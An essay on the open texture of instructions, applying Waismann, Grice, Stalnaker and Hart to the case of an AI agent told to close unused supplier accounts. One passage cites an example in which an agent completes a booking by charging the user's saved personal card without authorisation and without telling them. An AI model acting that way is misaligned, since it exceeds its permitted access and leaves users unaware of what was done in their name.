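# Open texture of instructions in situations the instruction-giver never contemplated

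## When an instruction meets a case its giver never considered

A person or machine carrying out an instruction may meet situations that its giver never considered. Usually the words or the evident purpose of the instruction still make the right course obvious. But sometimes neither the established use of the words nor the purpose behind them settles what to do. Philosophers call the permanent possibility of such cases *open texture*, a term that Friedrich Waismann introduced for concepts in the 1940s and H. L. A. Hart later applied to legal rules. The problem is old in law and has become common in computing, since companies now give AI systems tasks that run for hours without supervision.

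Suppose a manager tells a software agent with access to the purchasing system, "Close the supplier accounts we no longer use," and then spends the day in meetings. Some hours later, the agent has closed several dozen accounts without trouble and has three left.

In case A, the company has bought nothing from the supplier for years, but closing the account would destroy invoices that tax law requires the company to keep. In case B, a search under the supplier's name finds no recent orders, but the supplier has changed its name and its weekly deliveries still depend on this account. In case C, the company stopped using the account two years ago, but a local charity has been ordering through it, a possibility the manager has never considered.

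The manager is the instruction-giver, or giver for short, and whoever carries out the instruction, human or AI, is the agent. All three cases are unforeseen, meaning that the giver did not think of them when giving the instruction. The instruction may still determine what the agent should do in them.

### Words and conventions

The agent can start with the words. "Close", "account" and "use" mean what they do because English speakers keep using them in matching ways. David Lewis published the best-known theory of such matching in 1969, and according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026) it is arguably still the received view in philosophy. Lewis begins with coordination problems, in which people gain by fitting their actions together and could do so in more than one way. For example, two friends want to dine together, at Luigi's or at Fabio's. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they pick the same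 restaurant, whichever it is, and 0 if they do not.

A convention is a standing solution to a problem of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives Lewis's definition. A regularity in what the members of a group do in some recurrent situation is a convention if and only if five things are true, and the group has common knowledge of them (everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on):

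1. everyone conforms to the regularity;
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone prefers that everyone conform, so long as at least all but one do;
5. everyone would prefer that everyone conform to some rival regularity, incompatible with the first, so long as at least all but one conformed to that.

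The fifth condition makes conventions arbitrary, so the manager's agent could not learn what "account" means by studying accounts. The phrase "recurrent situation" matters more for this agent. Offices have closed dormant accounts many times, and people have settled ways of talking about it, but they hardly have one for accounts that the owner has abandoned and a neighbour has taken up.

Philosophers have objected to nearly every clause of the definition. Margaret Gilbert argues that a convention can survive when few people follow it, as with sending thank-you notes after a dinner party. She also argues that a convention concerns how people should behave as well as how they do. If Gilbert is right, the agent ought to follow English usage and not merely predict it, but the usage still has to extend to the case at hand.

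In case B, the wording of the instruction is nearly enough to settle what to do. The company does use this supplier, so the account is still in use, and the agent only needs to know the fact about the name. In case A, following the wording gives the wrong result. The company plainly no longer uses the account, so an agent that relied only on the literal meaning of the words would close it and destroy the records.

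### What the manager means

People mean more than their words do, and they can mean something without words. Paul Grice tried to explain how in *Meaning* (1957). Suppose a driver at night sees an oncoming car flash its lights and concludes that the other driver wants to let her know her own lights are off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* uses this example to explain the three intentions that Grice thought a person must have to mean something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* describes the counterexamples that led him from each intention to the next.

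The first is an intention to produce an effect in an audience, such as a belief. This intention alone is not enough. Jones leaves Smith's handkerchief at a murder scene so that the detective will suspect Smith. Jones wants to produce a belief, but nobody would say that Jones has *told* the detective anything, and the trick works only while the detective doesn't recognize it as a trick.

So Grice adds an intention that the audience recognise the first intention. This rules out the handkerchief case but not the case of a photograph. Andy shows Bob a picture of Bob's wife being unduly familiar with another man. Andy openly wants Bob to draw the obvious conclusion, but Bob would have drawn it from the picture alone, whatever Andy intended. Grice's last clause therefore requires the audience's recognition of the intention to be part of the reason for the effect. The driver, for example, believes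 that her lights are off *because* she sees that the other driver means her to believe it.

For instructions the effect is different. In 1957 Grice held that the speaker of an imperative intends the hearer to do something. In 1968 he changed this, so that the speaker intends the hearer to *intend* to do it, with the further hope that the deed will follow. The manager, then, means that the agent should close the unused accounts if and only if the manager types the sentence intending

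- (a) that the agent think the manager intends those accounts to end up closed, and
- (b) that the agent form the intention to close them, partly because of (a).

The argument holds whether or not software forms intentions in the full sense, as long as the agent acts as it does because of what it takes the manager to intend. This is also how following an instruction differs from responding to a switch. If the manager had pressed a button that runs a clean-up script, the accounts would have closed without anyone needing to understand what the manager meant.

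Grice's analysis has well-known counterexamples. A student who tells an examiner that the Battle of Waterloo took place in 1815 does not intend to make the examiner believe it, and a station announcer may not care whether any passenger believes an announcement about the London train. But these examples are statements, and the analysis fits instructions better, since a person who tells someone to close an account ordinarily wants the hearer to do it because they were told to.

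The theory also explains how an instruction can have unstated limits. Grice thought that hearers assume a speaker is being cooperative and work out what a cooperative speaker must have had in mind. If you tell a driver who is low on petrol that there is a station around the corner, you imply that it is open. You can cancel the implication by adding that you don't know whether it is. In case A, the manager would likewise have had to cancel the ordinary limit, with something like "and never mind the tax records", to get the invoices destroyed. Without that addition, a competent listener takes the limit as part of the request.

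Not everyone thinks listeners infer such limits. John Searle held that someone told to "cut the cake" reaches for a knife and not a lawnmower out of practical know-how, without reasoning about the speaker. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2023), in *In Conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the limits to context. In their example, a chatbot tells an unhappy user to do whatever makes them feel better. Nobody would take this as permission to bully a colleague, although the literal meaning of "whatever" does not exclude it. On either view, the manager did not tell the agent to break the law.

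### What both sides take for granted

An unstated limit depends on something the two parties share, usually called common ground. Stalnaker (2002) gives the standard definition in *Common Ground*. A proposition is common ground in a group if all members accept it for the purpose of the conversation, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe that all accept it, and so on.

A common belief requires more than matching private beliefs. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Common Ground* gives the example of Ken and Maggy, who have agreed to meet at the British Museum at noon. Each expects to meet there, but for this to be a common belief, each must also believe that they both expect it and are both aware that they do. Acceptance is looser than belief. If Alice calls someone "the man drinking a martini" and Bob knows that the glass holds Perrier, Bob may accept the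 description anyway because they both know whom she means.

Stalnaker calls a context defective when the parties are mistaken about what is common ground, and some defects are much easier to mend than others. The martini is an easy case, and so is case B, in which the manager assumes that the renamed supplier is the old one and the agent does not until it checks the delivery records. In a harder example, Alice gestures vaguely across a room and says "she is the senior senator from California". Bob can tell that Alice assumes one woman is the obvious referent, but he cannot tell which, so he cannot adopt the assumption. People also don't always know when a context is defective. In Stalnaker's logic, a common belief is always commonly believed to be one, but two people can lack a common belief without it being common belief that they lack it. The manager may suppose that "no longer use" is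 clear to both sides while the agent finds a gap in the instruction.

Colleagues repair such defects as they go. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes how one person presents something, the other signals understanding or asks a question, and the point joins their common ground once they agree. A manager and a software agent do less of this. Sterken and Kirkpatrick, in *Conversational Alignment With Artificial Intelligence in Context* (2025), observe that a prompt is the user's utterance but also has to stand in for the context that two people would have built up together. The user has to set out that context alone, before the agent starts.

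Sterken and Kirkpatrick call a system conversationally aligned when it handles context as human speakers do. Their eleven criteria include keeping track of shared assumptions, letting users inspect the system's picture of the context, and flagging when that picture seems wrong. They doubted that language models could meet these criteria. Text that falls outside a model's context window, the stretch of conversation it can process at once, drops out of the shared background, while a model that retains everything may run separate threads together. They were writing about the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3, and some of their examples have dated, but their observation about prompts still holds. The manager typed eight words, and everything else the two sides share has to come from company records, earlier exchanges and general knowledge of how offices work.

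*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) shows how much an agent needs from those sources. In one example, an agent has to fix a programming bug but doesn't realize that any fix must also work with older versions of the software. An experienced colleague might have known this without being told. Bansal and colleagues want common ground to cover the steps an agent plans to take as well as the user's goal, so that the user can correct a misconception before the agent does something irrevocable, such as destroying the invoices in case A.

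### Meaning something and wanting it

Grice's second clause distinguishes what a person communicates from what the person merely wants. Suppose one of the dormant accounts belongs to a firm run by an old friend of the manager, and the company has bought nothing from the firm for three years. The manager wants the account to stay open but doesn't say so, and hopes the agent will pass over it. The manager's *communicated intent* is what the manager meant the agent to recognise, and could expect it to recognise, from the instruction and its context. That includes closing the friend's account along with the rest. The manager's *private preference* is whatever the manager wants, whether or not anyone else knows about it. An agent that closes the account follows the instruction correctly, even though the result disappoints the manager.

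Writers on AI often treat what a person wants and what their instruction communicates as the same thing. The forum post *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy* proposes that an AI treat a person's words as evidence of what the person wants. This usually gives the right result, because people mostly ask for what they want. The friend's account is the exception. An agent that had read the manager's email might well work out the manager's preference, but the manager would still not have communicated it by typing the instruction.

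In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six things one might try to align an AI system with. The last column below applies each to the friend's account.

| Target | The agent does what… | The friend's account |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | the person literally tells it to do | Close it |
| Expressed intentions | the person intends it to do | Close it |
| Revealed preferences | the person's behaviour shows they prefer | Keep it, if the manager has spared it in earlier clean-ups |
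| Informed preferences | the person would want if rational and informed | Depends on what the manager would think after learning the costs |
| Interests | is objectively best for the person | Probably close it, since favours to friends can end careers |
| Values | it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this | Probably close it, since the account is the company's |

Communicated intent belongs in the second row. Private preference has no row of its own, though revealed preferences are supposed to be evidence of it. The fourth row is closely related to hypothetical preference, which is what the giver would have wanted had they considered the case.

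Gabriel does not think expressed intentions are enough, because people intend foolish and harmful things. A fast system will also meet unforeseen situations for which its operator has no well-formed intention. Here Gabriel cites Michael Bratman's point that intentions belong to plans that are typically partial, with details left for later. Gabriel ends by favouring values, specifically principles that combine a person's direction with objective limits. One can accept such limits and still ask the narrower question of what the instruction itself directs the agent to do.

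### The case for communicated intent

For that narrower question, communicated intent has a strong claim because the giver has put it where the agent can find it. Stalnaker says that speaker's meaning has a kind of openness, because speakers act expecting others to recognise their intention to communicate. A giver has no such expectation about a private wish, so an agent that misses one has failed to guess it rather than misunderstood the giver.

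Other people can check it, too. An auditor who has the instruction, the records and knowledge of how the company works can judge the agent's actions without knowing what the manager was thinking. The auditor can say that the agent should have kept the invoices in case A, should have left the account in case B alone, and was right to close the friend's account. A judgement that a third party can reach in this way is *publicly checkable*. Preferences are harder to check like this. Gabriel notes that many different sets of goals fit any given stretch of behaviour, and that behaviour gives little information about situations a person rarely meets.

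Because others can check it, they can hold the giver to it. The manager has no grounds to complain afterwards that the agent should have spared the friend's firm. Likewise, if an agent closes an active account, neither the agent nor the company that built it can justify the closure by claiming that the manager wanted, deep down, to be rid of that supplier.

An agent can deserve praise for ignoring a wish it could have detected, even though good assistants pick up on hints. The giver means a hint to be picked up, so it already counts as communicated. The manager dropped no hint about the friend's firm, possibly because the wish would look bad in writing. An agent that acted on the wish anyway would take the choice of what to ask for away from the manager, and would spare the manager from answering for it.

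Grice's account of meaning raises a more serious difficulty. If meaning depends on the speaker's intentions, it seems to be as hidden from an auditor as any wish. Part of the reply is a distinction that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws between what determines a speaker's meaning and what lets a hearer discover it. The first is the intention, and the second is the words and context. But the words and context also limit what a speaker can intend to convey. Nobody who knows English would say "I know where the keys are" to convey that ostriches are flightless, because it would be irrational to expect anyone to understand. A speaker who intends to be understood has to rely on evidence that the hearer also has, and an auditor can usually get the same evidence.

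An auditor can usually, but not always, recover the giver's intention from an instruction. If a manager types "supplier" but means "customer", no auditor will recover that intention from the sentence. On a strict reading of Grice's analysis, the intention would still determine what the manager meant. Communicated intent also requires that the manager could expect the agent to recognise the intention, which was not possible here. This requirement departs from Grice, but it is needed to make communicated intent checkable.

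Some recent evidence suggests that others can recover intent from context. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) gave six small open models messages in which a sender presents something they have made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. The messages differed only in their lead-in. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, separated the two intentions perfectly in all six models. When the setting only implied the wish (a present for a parent, say, or a piece for a portfolio), the probe was still right 87 to 95 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for a classifier that saw only the words. Even so, three of the six models offered feedback on 35 to 43 per cent of the messages whose senders wanted only recognition. Kwon also wrote every message around one of the two intentions, so the study did not test messages whose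 senders had no definite intention.

The auditor's view is useful even when a task looks like a success. *SPEAR* (2026), a set of principles for people working with agents, gives the example of an agent that completes a booking by charging the user's saved personal card, and the user never learns of the substitution. A reviewer could determine whether anything in the request or the log authorised that card without knowing how the user feels about credit cards.

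### The charity's account

In case C the auditor has much less guidance. The company no longer uses the account in the sense that it does not order through it, but the account is still used every month under the company's name. English speakers have no settled practice that favours either description. The manager had no intention about the charity for the agent to recognise. The evident purpose of the instruction does not obviously help, because this account should be the first to go if the manager wanted to remove accounts that nobody at the company is watching, but should stay if the aim was to clear out inactive accounts without disturbing active ones.

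The lack of common ground is deeper here than in Stalnaker's harder example. When Alice gestured across the room, she had a particular woman in mind, and Bob could have found out which one by asking. The manager has no such prior thought about the charity and, if asked, would have to make a decision.

An *open case* is an unforeseen case that words, conventions, common ground and shared purpose together leave undecided. Case C looks like one. But case A might also have looked like one to somebody who assumed that a giver can communicate only what the giver has thought of, and there the manager's meaning seemed to cover invoices the manager had never thought about. Does the manager's meaning also settle what to do about the charity, or does it leave that undecided?

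## Waismann on why no definition covers every case

The charity's account raises a problem first about words and then about the manager's intentions. Anyone who speaks English knows what it means to use an account, but the agent can't tell from that alone whether the company uses this one. Friedrich Waismann thought that most of our words for things in the world leave some cases undecided in this way, and that no definition could settle them all.

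Waismann had been a member of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who tied meaning to observation, and had worked with Ludwig Wittgenstein before moving to Oxford in 1939. He published the idea of open texture in 1945, in the symposium paper *Verifiability*. His German name for it meant "the porosity of concepts". William Kneale suggested the English term, according to Ogleznev (2022) in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*.

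In the paper, Waismann argued against verificationism, the view that a statement's meaning lies in the method of checking it. On that view, some set of observations should conclusively establish that there is a cat next door. Waismann replied that none could, because nobody has fixed what counts as a cat in every circumstance. Margalit remarked in *Open Texture* (1979) that nobody defended complete verificationism any more, but Waismann's point about definitions does not depend on anyone holding that view.

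### The argument

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People introduce a concept to tell some things apart from others, and they limit it only in the directions that this purpose requires.
2. Any real thing has more features than a description can list, so there are always further directions in which the concept has no limit.
3. Nobody can survey those directions in advance, and a new discovery may make any of them matter.
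4. A definition sets limits only in the directions its authors have thought of.
5. So however carefully people define such a concept, there could still be a case that the definition does not decide.

Gold illustrates the first premise. People needed to tell gold from other metals and from alloys, and they stopped devising tests once they had ones that worked. Waismann illustrated the second by describing his own right hand, in a passage quoted in *Why Open Texture?* (Imocrante and Zanetti, 2020). He could give its size, shape and colour, then its tissue, its cells and the chemistry of its bones, and there would always be something to add. A description of a triangle, by contrast, is complete once it gives the lengths of the three sides.

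The fourth premise is easier to doubt, because a definition could include a catch-all, such as a rule that whatever passes these tests is gold and no other feature matters. That rule does cover directions nobody has thought of. But it is only as definite as the words in it, and the meanings of "test" and "pass" also have gaps.

This reply keeps the conclusion but makes the explanation circular, as Imocrante and Zanetti point out. Concepts are open because their definitions are incomplete, definitions are incomplete because descriptions are, and descriptions are incomplete because the concepts in them are open. Imocrante and Zanetti try to avoid the circle by using Waismann's remark that scientific laws hold only if "no disturbing factors" are present, a condition that nobody can state in full. They suspect that this approach leads back to the same circle.

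Waismann gave a good reason to expect that most empirical concepts are open-textured, though he did not prove that all of them must be. People stop drawing limits when they have enough for their present needs, and a gap in one word carries over into the definitions that use it. This weaker conclusion is enough for instructions, because a manager who types eight words before a meeting stops drawing limits much sooner than a chemist defining a substance.

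### The cat and the gold

Waismann imagines going next door to check whether a cat is there. He sees a cat, strokes it and makes it purr. Later the creature grows to a gigantic size, or revives from death under conditions in which normal cats stay dead. Waismann asks whether it is a cat with extraordinary properties or belongs to a new species.

In the past, the shape, the purr, the modest size and the mortality always came together, so speakers never had to settle which of these a creature could lose and still be a cat. Someone who now insists "it's still a cat" may be making a sensible choice, but they are not reporting a rule everybody already followed. Ogleznev notes that J. L. Austin made much the same point at about the same time, with a goldfinch that explodes or quotes Virginia Woolf. Austin thought we would not know what to say about such a bird, rather than that we would say we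 had been wrong to call it a goldfinch.

The problem with "cat", an everyday word, also arises with "gold", which seems to have an exact definition. Waismann used gold's spectrum, the characteristic lines of light that it emits, as the definition. Suppose chemists find a substance that looks like gold and passes every chemical test for gold, but also gives off a new sort of radiation. They can amend the definition to include or exclude the substance, but neither amendment will cover the next unforeseen discovery. Waismann anticipated the objection that such things do not happen. He answered that they *might* happen, and that this was enough for his purpose. He concluded that "there will always remain a margin of uncertainty", in a passage that Zeifert quotes in *Rethinking Hart*.

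In *Open Texture and Analyticity*, Shapiro and Roberts (2019) turn these examples into a definition. A predicate P is open-textured if there could be an object *a* such that neither the established use of P nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether P applies to *a*.

This definition requires only that such an object *could* exist, so "cat" is open-textured even if every cat that ever lives is ordinary. It also includes the non-linguistic facts, so whether the word applies must stay open even for someone who knows everything about the creature. Established use covers attempts to stipulate a meaning as well as everyday talk.

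Waismann made an exception for mathematics, whose concepts he called closed. Shapiro (2025), in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, disagrees, citing the history of the word "polyhedron" from Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*. Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, relates the numbers of corners (V), edges (E) and faces (F) of a polyhedron. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, and 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

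The hollow cube is either a counterexample to Euler's theorem or not a polyhedron, and mathematicians had proved theorems about polyhedra since antiquity without needing to decide which. Some dismissed such solids as monsters, some restricted the theorem, and others looked for a more general one covering both kinds of solid. Shapiro thinks that earlier use favoured none of these responses and that several proved fruitful. Later definitions of "polyhedron" seem to leave no gaps. So open texture is more widespread than Waismann thought, but at least in mathematics, people can apparently sometimes remove it.

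### Vagueness, ambiguity, generality and ignorance

An instruction can leave an agent uncertain in several other ways, which have different remedies.

"Flag the large invoices" is *vague*, since we can expect some invoices to be neither clearly large nor clearly not large. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, models this kind of uncertainty with the word "tall". Suppose the threshold for a tall man follows a bell curve centred on 180 cm, with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The probability that a man's height exceeds the threshold is then about 16 per cent at 175 cm, 50 per cent at 180 cm and 84 per cent at 185 cm. The doubtful cases lie along a familiar scale, so they can be settled by picking a point on it, as the manager could by saying "over £10,000".

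Until somebody imagined the gigantic cat, there was no such scale for it. Waismann said that more accurate rules can remedy vagueness but not open texture, which he called "something like the possibility of vagueness". Ogleznev compares this to the possibility of error, which is not itself an error. A word can be both vague and open-textured. "Bald" is vague because nobody has said how many hairs a bald man may have. Imocrante and Zanetti repeat Fenner Tanswell's example of a person with two heads, one hairless and the other not. Fixing a number of hairs would not settle whether that person is bald.

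The border between open texture and vagueness is not sharp, though. Shapiro admits that the definition above also seems to fit borderline cases of vague words, at least on some views of vagueness. He separates the two by saying that cases of open texture typically come "out of the blue", and adds that the term "open texture" is itself open-textured. This need not be a serious problem for an agent, which mainly needs to know whether people have met this sort of doubt before. If they have, there is often a customary way of handling it.

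"Order ten mice for the lab" is *ambiguous*. It might mean animals or computer equipment, and each meaning is well established. The giver had one of them in mind, so the agent has something to find out. (Égré counts vagueness as a form of ambiguity in which the competing meanings lie very close together, like "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm".)

"Buy a chair for reception" is merely *general*. It does not specify a colour or a maker, but it can still be clear whether the thing the agent buys is a chair. A blue chair and a green one both satisfy the instruction, so the agent can choose between them without having to decide what the word "chair" covers.

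An agent told to "Pay the invoices that arrived before Friday" may be *ignorant* of when an invoice arrived because someone has smudged the date stamp on the envelope, but the invoice still arrived on a definite day. Case B, with the renamed supplier, involved the same kind of ignorance. Checking can also be endless when no word has open texture. Waismann's example was Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody can verify it by going through the even numbers one at a time, although "even" and "prime" are exactly defined.

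Ignorance and open texture are easy to confuse if we look only at an image classifier's scores. Égré finds open texture when even the most probable label for a picture gets a very low probability, so that the thing pictured seems to fit no existing category. But a badly blurred photograph of a daisy could produce low scores too. A better photograph would settle what the daisy is, but it wouldn't settle what to call Waismann's gigantic cat.

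### What happened to "mother"

Open texture also occurs outside thought experiments. Suppose a hospital once told its clerks, "Enter the mother's medical history for every newborn." For a long time this caused no trouble, because the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. She usually raised the child too, and where she did not, people spoke of adoptive mothers and stepmothers. With egg donation and surrogacy, one woman can produce the egg, another carry the child, and a third raise it.

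Clerks applied the word "mother" without hesitation, and it was not vague. Shapiro and Roberts, who take the example from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy, explain what happened as the failure of a *presupposition*, something speakers take for granted when they use a word. Speakers assumed that one woman filled all the roles, so they never had to decide which role made her the mother. The cat example works the same way, since people who talk about cats assume that dead cats do not revive. Shapiro and Roberts do not claim that every instance of open texture has this origin, and they use "presupposition" more loosely than linguists do.

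The form has room for only one woman's history, and the clerk cannot use the hospital's purpose to decide whose to record. Inherited disease is a reason to record the history of the woman who provided the egg, and infections during pregnancy are a reason to record that of the woman who gave birth.

Shapiro and Roberts describe three repairs that a community can make:

- It can decide the new cases one way or the other. The hospital might rule that the mother is whoever gives birth.
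- It can let the word take several senses, or let the sense depend on who is speaking and why. A geneticist and a guest at a family party may already mean different women by "her mother".
- It can coin new terms, such as "genetic mother" and "gestational mother", and print a form with two boxes.

None of these fixes the word's meaning for every possible case. In mitochondrial donation, an egg carries nearly all its DNA from one woman and a little from another, so even "genetic mother" doesn't clearly settle who the mother is.

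All three repairs come after the new case has turned up, and the people who use the word have to make them. A clerk with a single box to fill cannot look up which woman "mother" had meant all along, so the clerk makes a small decision on the hospital's behalf whichever name goes in the box.

The hospital's instruction worked well for decades. Shapiro and Roberts call a term *precise* if its application is determinate in every possible situation, and *clear* if it is defined well enough for the situations in which people mean to use it. Very few words are precise, but communication needs only clarity, so the hospital was not at fault for writing "mother".

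### Whether nature has already decided

Many philosophers would say that gold was the wrong example for Waismann to choose. Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke argued in the 1970s that words for natural kinds, such as substances and species, work differently from words like "chair". On this view, "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of the stuff that people have normally called gold, and it refers to that same kind in every possible situation. Speakers don't need to know what that nature is and can leave it to scientists to find out.

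Chemists now define gold by its atomic number, 79, and it seems natural to say that they learned more about gold rather than changed the word's meaning. The radiating substance then presents no puzzle about meaning, because it is gold if and only if its atoms have 79 protons, whatever people would have said beforehand. What Waismann took for open texture would be ordinary ignorance. The same approach might even work for the cat. If descent makes something a cat, then the monster next door is a cat as long as its parents were.

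Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics, but they doubt that it helps much. The theory applies only to situations with the same natural divisions as ours, and Waismann's stranger examples may not share them. It is also unclear what makes a word a natural-kind term. If it depends on speakers intending the word as one, it is unclear which speakers count and how anyone can tell what they intend. People also sort things for many purposes besides science. A cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a botanist groups them with oranges, and the cook is not making a mistake in botany. Putnam agreed that which properties count as important depends on our interests, though he gave priority to scientific ones.

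The objection seems to succeed against the example of the radiating gold, at least if people are speaking as chemists. It has much less force against the words in instructions to office software. Shapiro and Roberts find open texture intuitively right for words for artefacts, such as "car" and "house", and the same should hold for words for commercial arrangements. An account has no hidden structure for scientists to discover, so if established practice does not settle whether the company uses the charity's account, nothing else can.

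### Wittgenstein's version

Hanoch Ben-Yami accepts that open texture exists but thinks Waismann explained it badly. In *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* (2025), he traces the idea to Wittgenstein, whose drafts Waismann had access to, and recommends returning to Wittgenstein's original account. He argues that Waismann failed to separate questions of meaning from questions of knowledge and wrongly assumed that only definitions draw boundaries. He also rejects Waismann's descriptions of open texture as the possibility of vagueness and of vagueness as a fluctuating use of words.

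The passage about the cat clearly shows the first fault. Waismann asks whether he can be *certain* that there is a cat next door, which is a question about knowledge, and then asks what he should *say* if it grew to a gigantic size, which is a question about meaning. If the thing next door turned out to be a clockwork toy, he would have been wrong about the facts, but the meaning of "cat" would not be in doubt. If it grew gigantic, he could know all the facts and still not know whether to call it a cat. Shapiro and Roberts also advise readers not to make too much of Waismann's talk of verification, and their definition avoids the problem because it takes the non-linguistic facts as given. Ben-Yami's complaint therefore counts much more against Waismann's presentation than against the concept as people now define it.

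The complaint about definitions matters more for instructions, which rarely come with any. Ben-Yami (2015), in *Vagueness and Family Resemblance*, sets out Wittgenstein's alternative. People explain "game" by describing some games and adding that these and similar things are called games. This explanation is complete, and there is no unstated definition behind it. If people cannot say where games end, they are not ignorant of anything. As Wittgenstein writes, "We don't know the boundaries because none have been drawn."

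Wittgenstein's best example is tennis. Its rules do not say how high a player may throw the ball, yet it is still a game. Someone who points at a patch of ground about a metre across and says "Stay roughly here" has drawn a boundary, though a blurred one. Nobody has drawn even a blurred boundary for the height of a throw, because the height has never made any difference. If it ever did, the players would have to invent a rule. Ben-Yami says that this would not sharpen the earlier practice in the way that a scientific definition sharpens the meaning of "one gram".

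This fits case C better than anything in Waismann does. The way people talk about using accounts has never depended on whether outsiders order through a company's account, so they have drawn no line there, sharp or blurred.

Ben-Yami adds a point about numbers. When mathematicians invented complex numbers, nothing in earlier use determined whether these were numbers too. The decision to call them numbers may have been natural, even obvious, but he insists that it still *extended* the concept. An agent that finds one way of going on much more natural than another may be right to prefer it, but it should not conclude that the word already had that meaning. (None of this implies the more radical doubt, which Kripke drew from Wittgenstein, about whether past use settles even the familiar cases.)

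### The words of the manager's instruction

The instruction "Close the supplier accounts we no longer use" contains no technical terms, and most of its words are open-textured. For each of those words, the table gives an assumption that people in an office ordinarily make and one way that assumption could fail.

| Word | Taken for granted | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| close | Orders, payments and access all end together | New software blocks orders while the supplier can still send invoices |
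| supplier | The seller is a separate business | The company buys the firm, which goes on delivering as one of its departments |
| account | One supplier has one contract and one login | A merger leaves three logins under one contract, two of them idle |
| we, use | Whoever orders in the company's name works for it | A charity orders through the account |

"No longer" is mainly vague. An account last active five months ago is a familiar kind of borderline case, and the manager could settle it by specifying a number of months.

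In case C, the gap is in "we" and "use" taken together. Established usage doesn't determine whether orders that somebody else places under the company's name and on its terms count as the company's use. Reading every invoice and delivery note would not bring the agent any closer to an answer.

A more careful manager might have typed "Close the accounts that nobody has ordered through for a year," which would keep the charity's account open. Or the manager might have typed "Close the accounts that none of our staff has ordered through for a year," which would close it. A manager who had never thought about the charity could easily have written either version, and either would give the agent a definite answer that nobody had chosen. Whether the agent should act on such an answer depends on the instruction's purpose, and Hart argued that the purpose of a legal rule can be unsettled too.

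## Hart on rules whose aim is unsettled in new cases

H. L. A. Hart, professor of jurisprudence at Oxford, asked what people under a rule should do when something happens that its makers did not expect. He discussed the question in a 1957 lecture at Harvard, published as *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). In part of the lecture he answered the American legal realists, who in the 1930s had stressed how little of what courts do is deduction from rules. Hart agreed with them about hard cases but thought they exaggerated how much of the law such cases make up.

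Hart's example was a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart said that general words must have standard instances that nobody doubts, or people could not communicate. He called these the *core* of settled meaning. Around the core is a *penumbra* of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard ones and lack others. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks Hart almost certainly took the example from a 1931 case in which the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a stolen aeroplane was a "vehicle".

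A judge can deduce from a ban on vehicles in the park that cars must stay out, but somebody has to decide whether roller skates count as vehicles under the rule before the judge can deduce anything about them. Hart insisted that somebody has to take responsibility for that decision. A judge can have good reasons for it that fall short of proof, usually about the rule's purpose, so it need not be arbitrary.

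Hart developed the point in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, the seventh chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), using Waismann's term "open texture". The chapter begins with two fathers teaching their sons how to behave in church. One takes off his hat and tells his son to watch, so the boy has to work out which details matter, such as which hand to use and whether to put the hat under the seat. The other says that every man and boy must take off his hat on entering a church, which seems to save his son the guesswork.

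Hart thought that stating a rule in general words removes less doubt than it seems to. In a doubtful case, the words do little more than point to an example, such as the car, and whoever applies the rule has to decide whether the new case is sufficiently like it in the relevant respects. Rules of interpretation can reduce the doubt but can't remove it, because they also consist of general words. The manager's agent faces the same question about the charity's account, which resembles the dormant accounts in that no employee orders through it, but differs from them in that goods still arrive every month.

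### The two handicaps and the toy car

Better drafting would not solve the problem, in Hart's view, because anyone who makes rules in advance has two handicaps:

- *Relative ignorance of fact.* Rule-makers cannot know all the combinations of circumstances that the future will bring.
- *Relative indeterminacy of aim.* They have not settled what they want in the circumstances they did not foresee.

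Hart says legislators can't provide for every possible case in advance because "we are men, not gods". They could do so, and judges could apply the rules mechanically, if the world had a finite number of features and we knew all of them and every way they could combine.

Hart uses the example of a toy car to explain indeterminacy of aim, which has no counterpart in Waismann's argument about gold. Suppose a town council bans vehicles from the park with cars, buses and motorcycles in mind. It has chosen peace and quiet over the convenience of people who want to drive there. Then a child arrives with an electric toy car. The council has never compared quiet with the pleasure children get from such toys, so its earlier choice does not determine how much quiet it would give up for that pleasure.

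When the council does consider the toy car, it weighs the two interests and chooses between them. According to Hart, this choice makes the council's aim more determinate and incidentally settles what "vehicle" means in this rule. The council is not reporting an aim it already had, because it had not decided anything about toy cars before.

Hart slightly overstates the connection when he says that the inability to anticipate "brings with it" the unsettled aim. A council that cared about quiet above everything else would have nothing left to settle, even about machines nobody had yet invented. Ignorance of the future leaves an aim unsettled only when rule-makers care about several things and have compared them only in the cases they thought of.

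An unsettled aim is a bigger problem for some rules than for others. Hart points out that lawmakers can ban killing in advance without prejudging much, because few circumstances make a killing acceptable and people can describe most of them simply, as with self-defence. An instruction never to send anyone a customer's password is similar. "Close the supplier accounts we no longer use" is different, because closing a dormant account is a small convenience that many things could outweigh.

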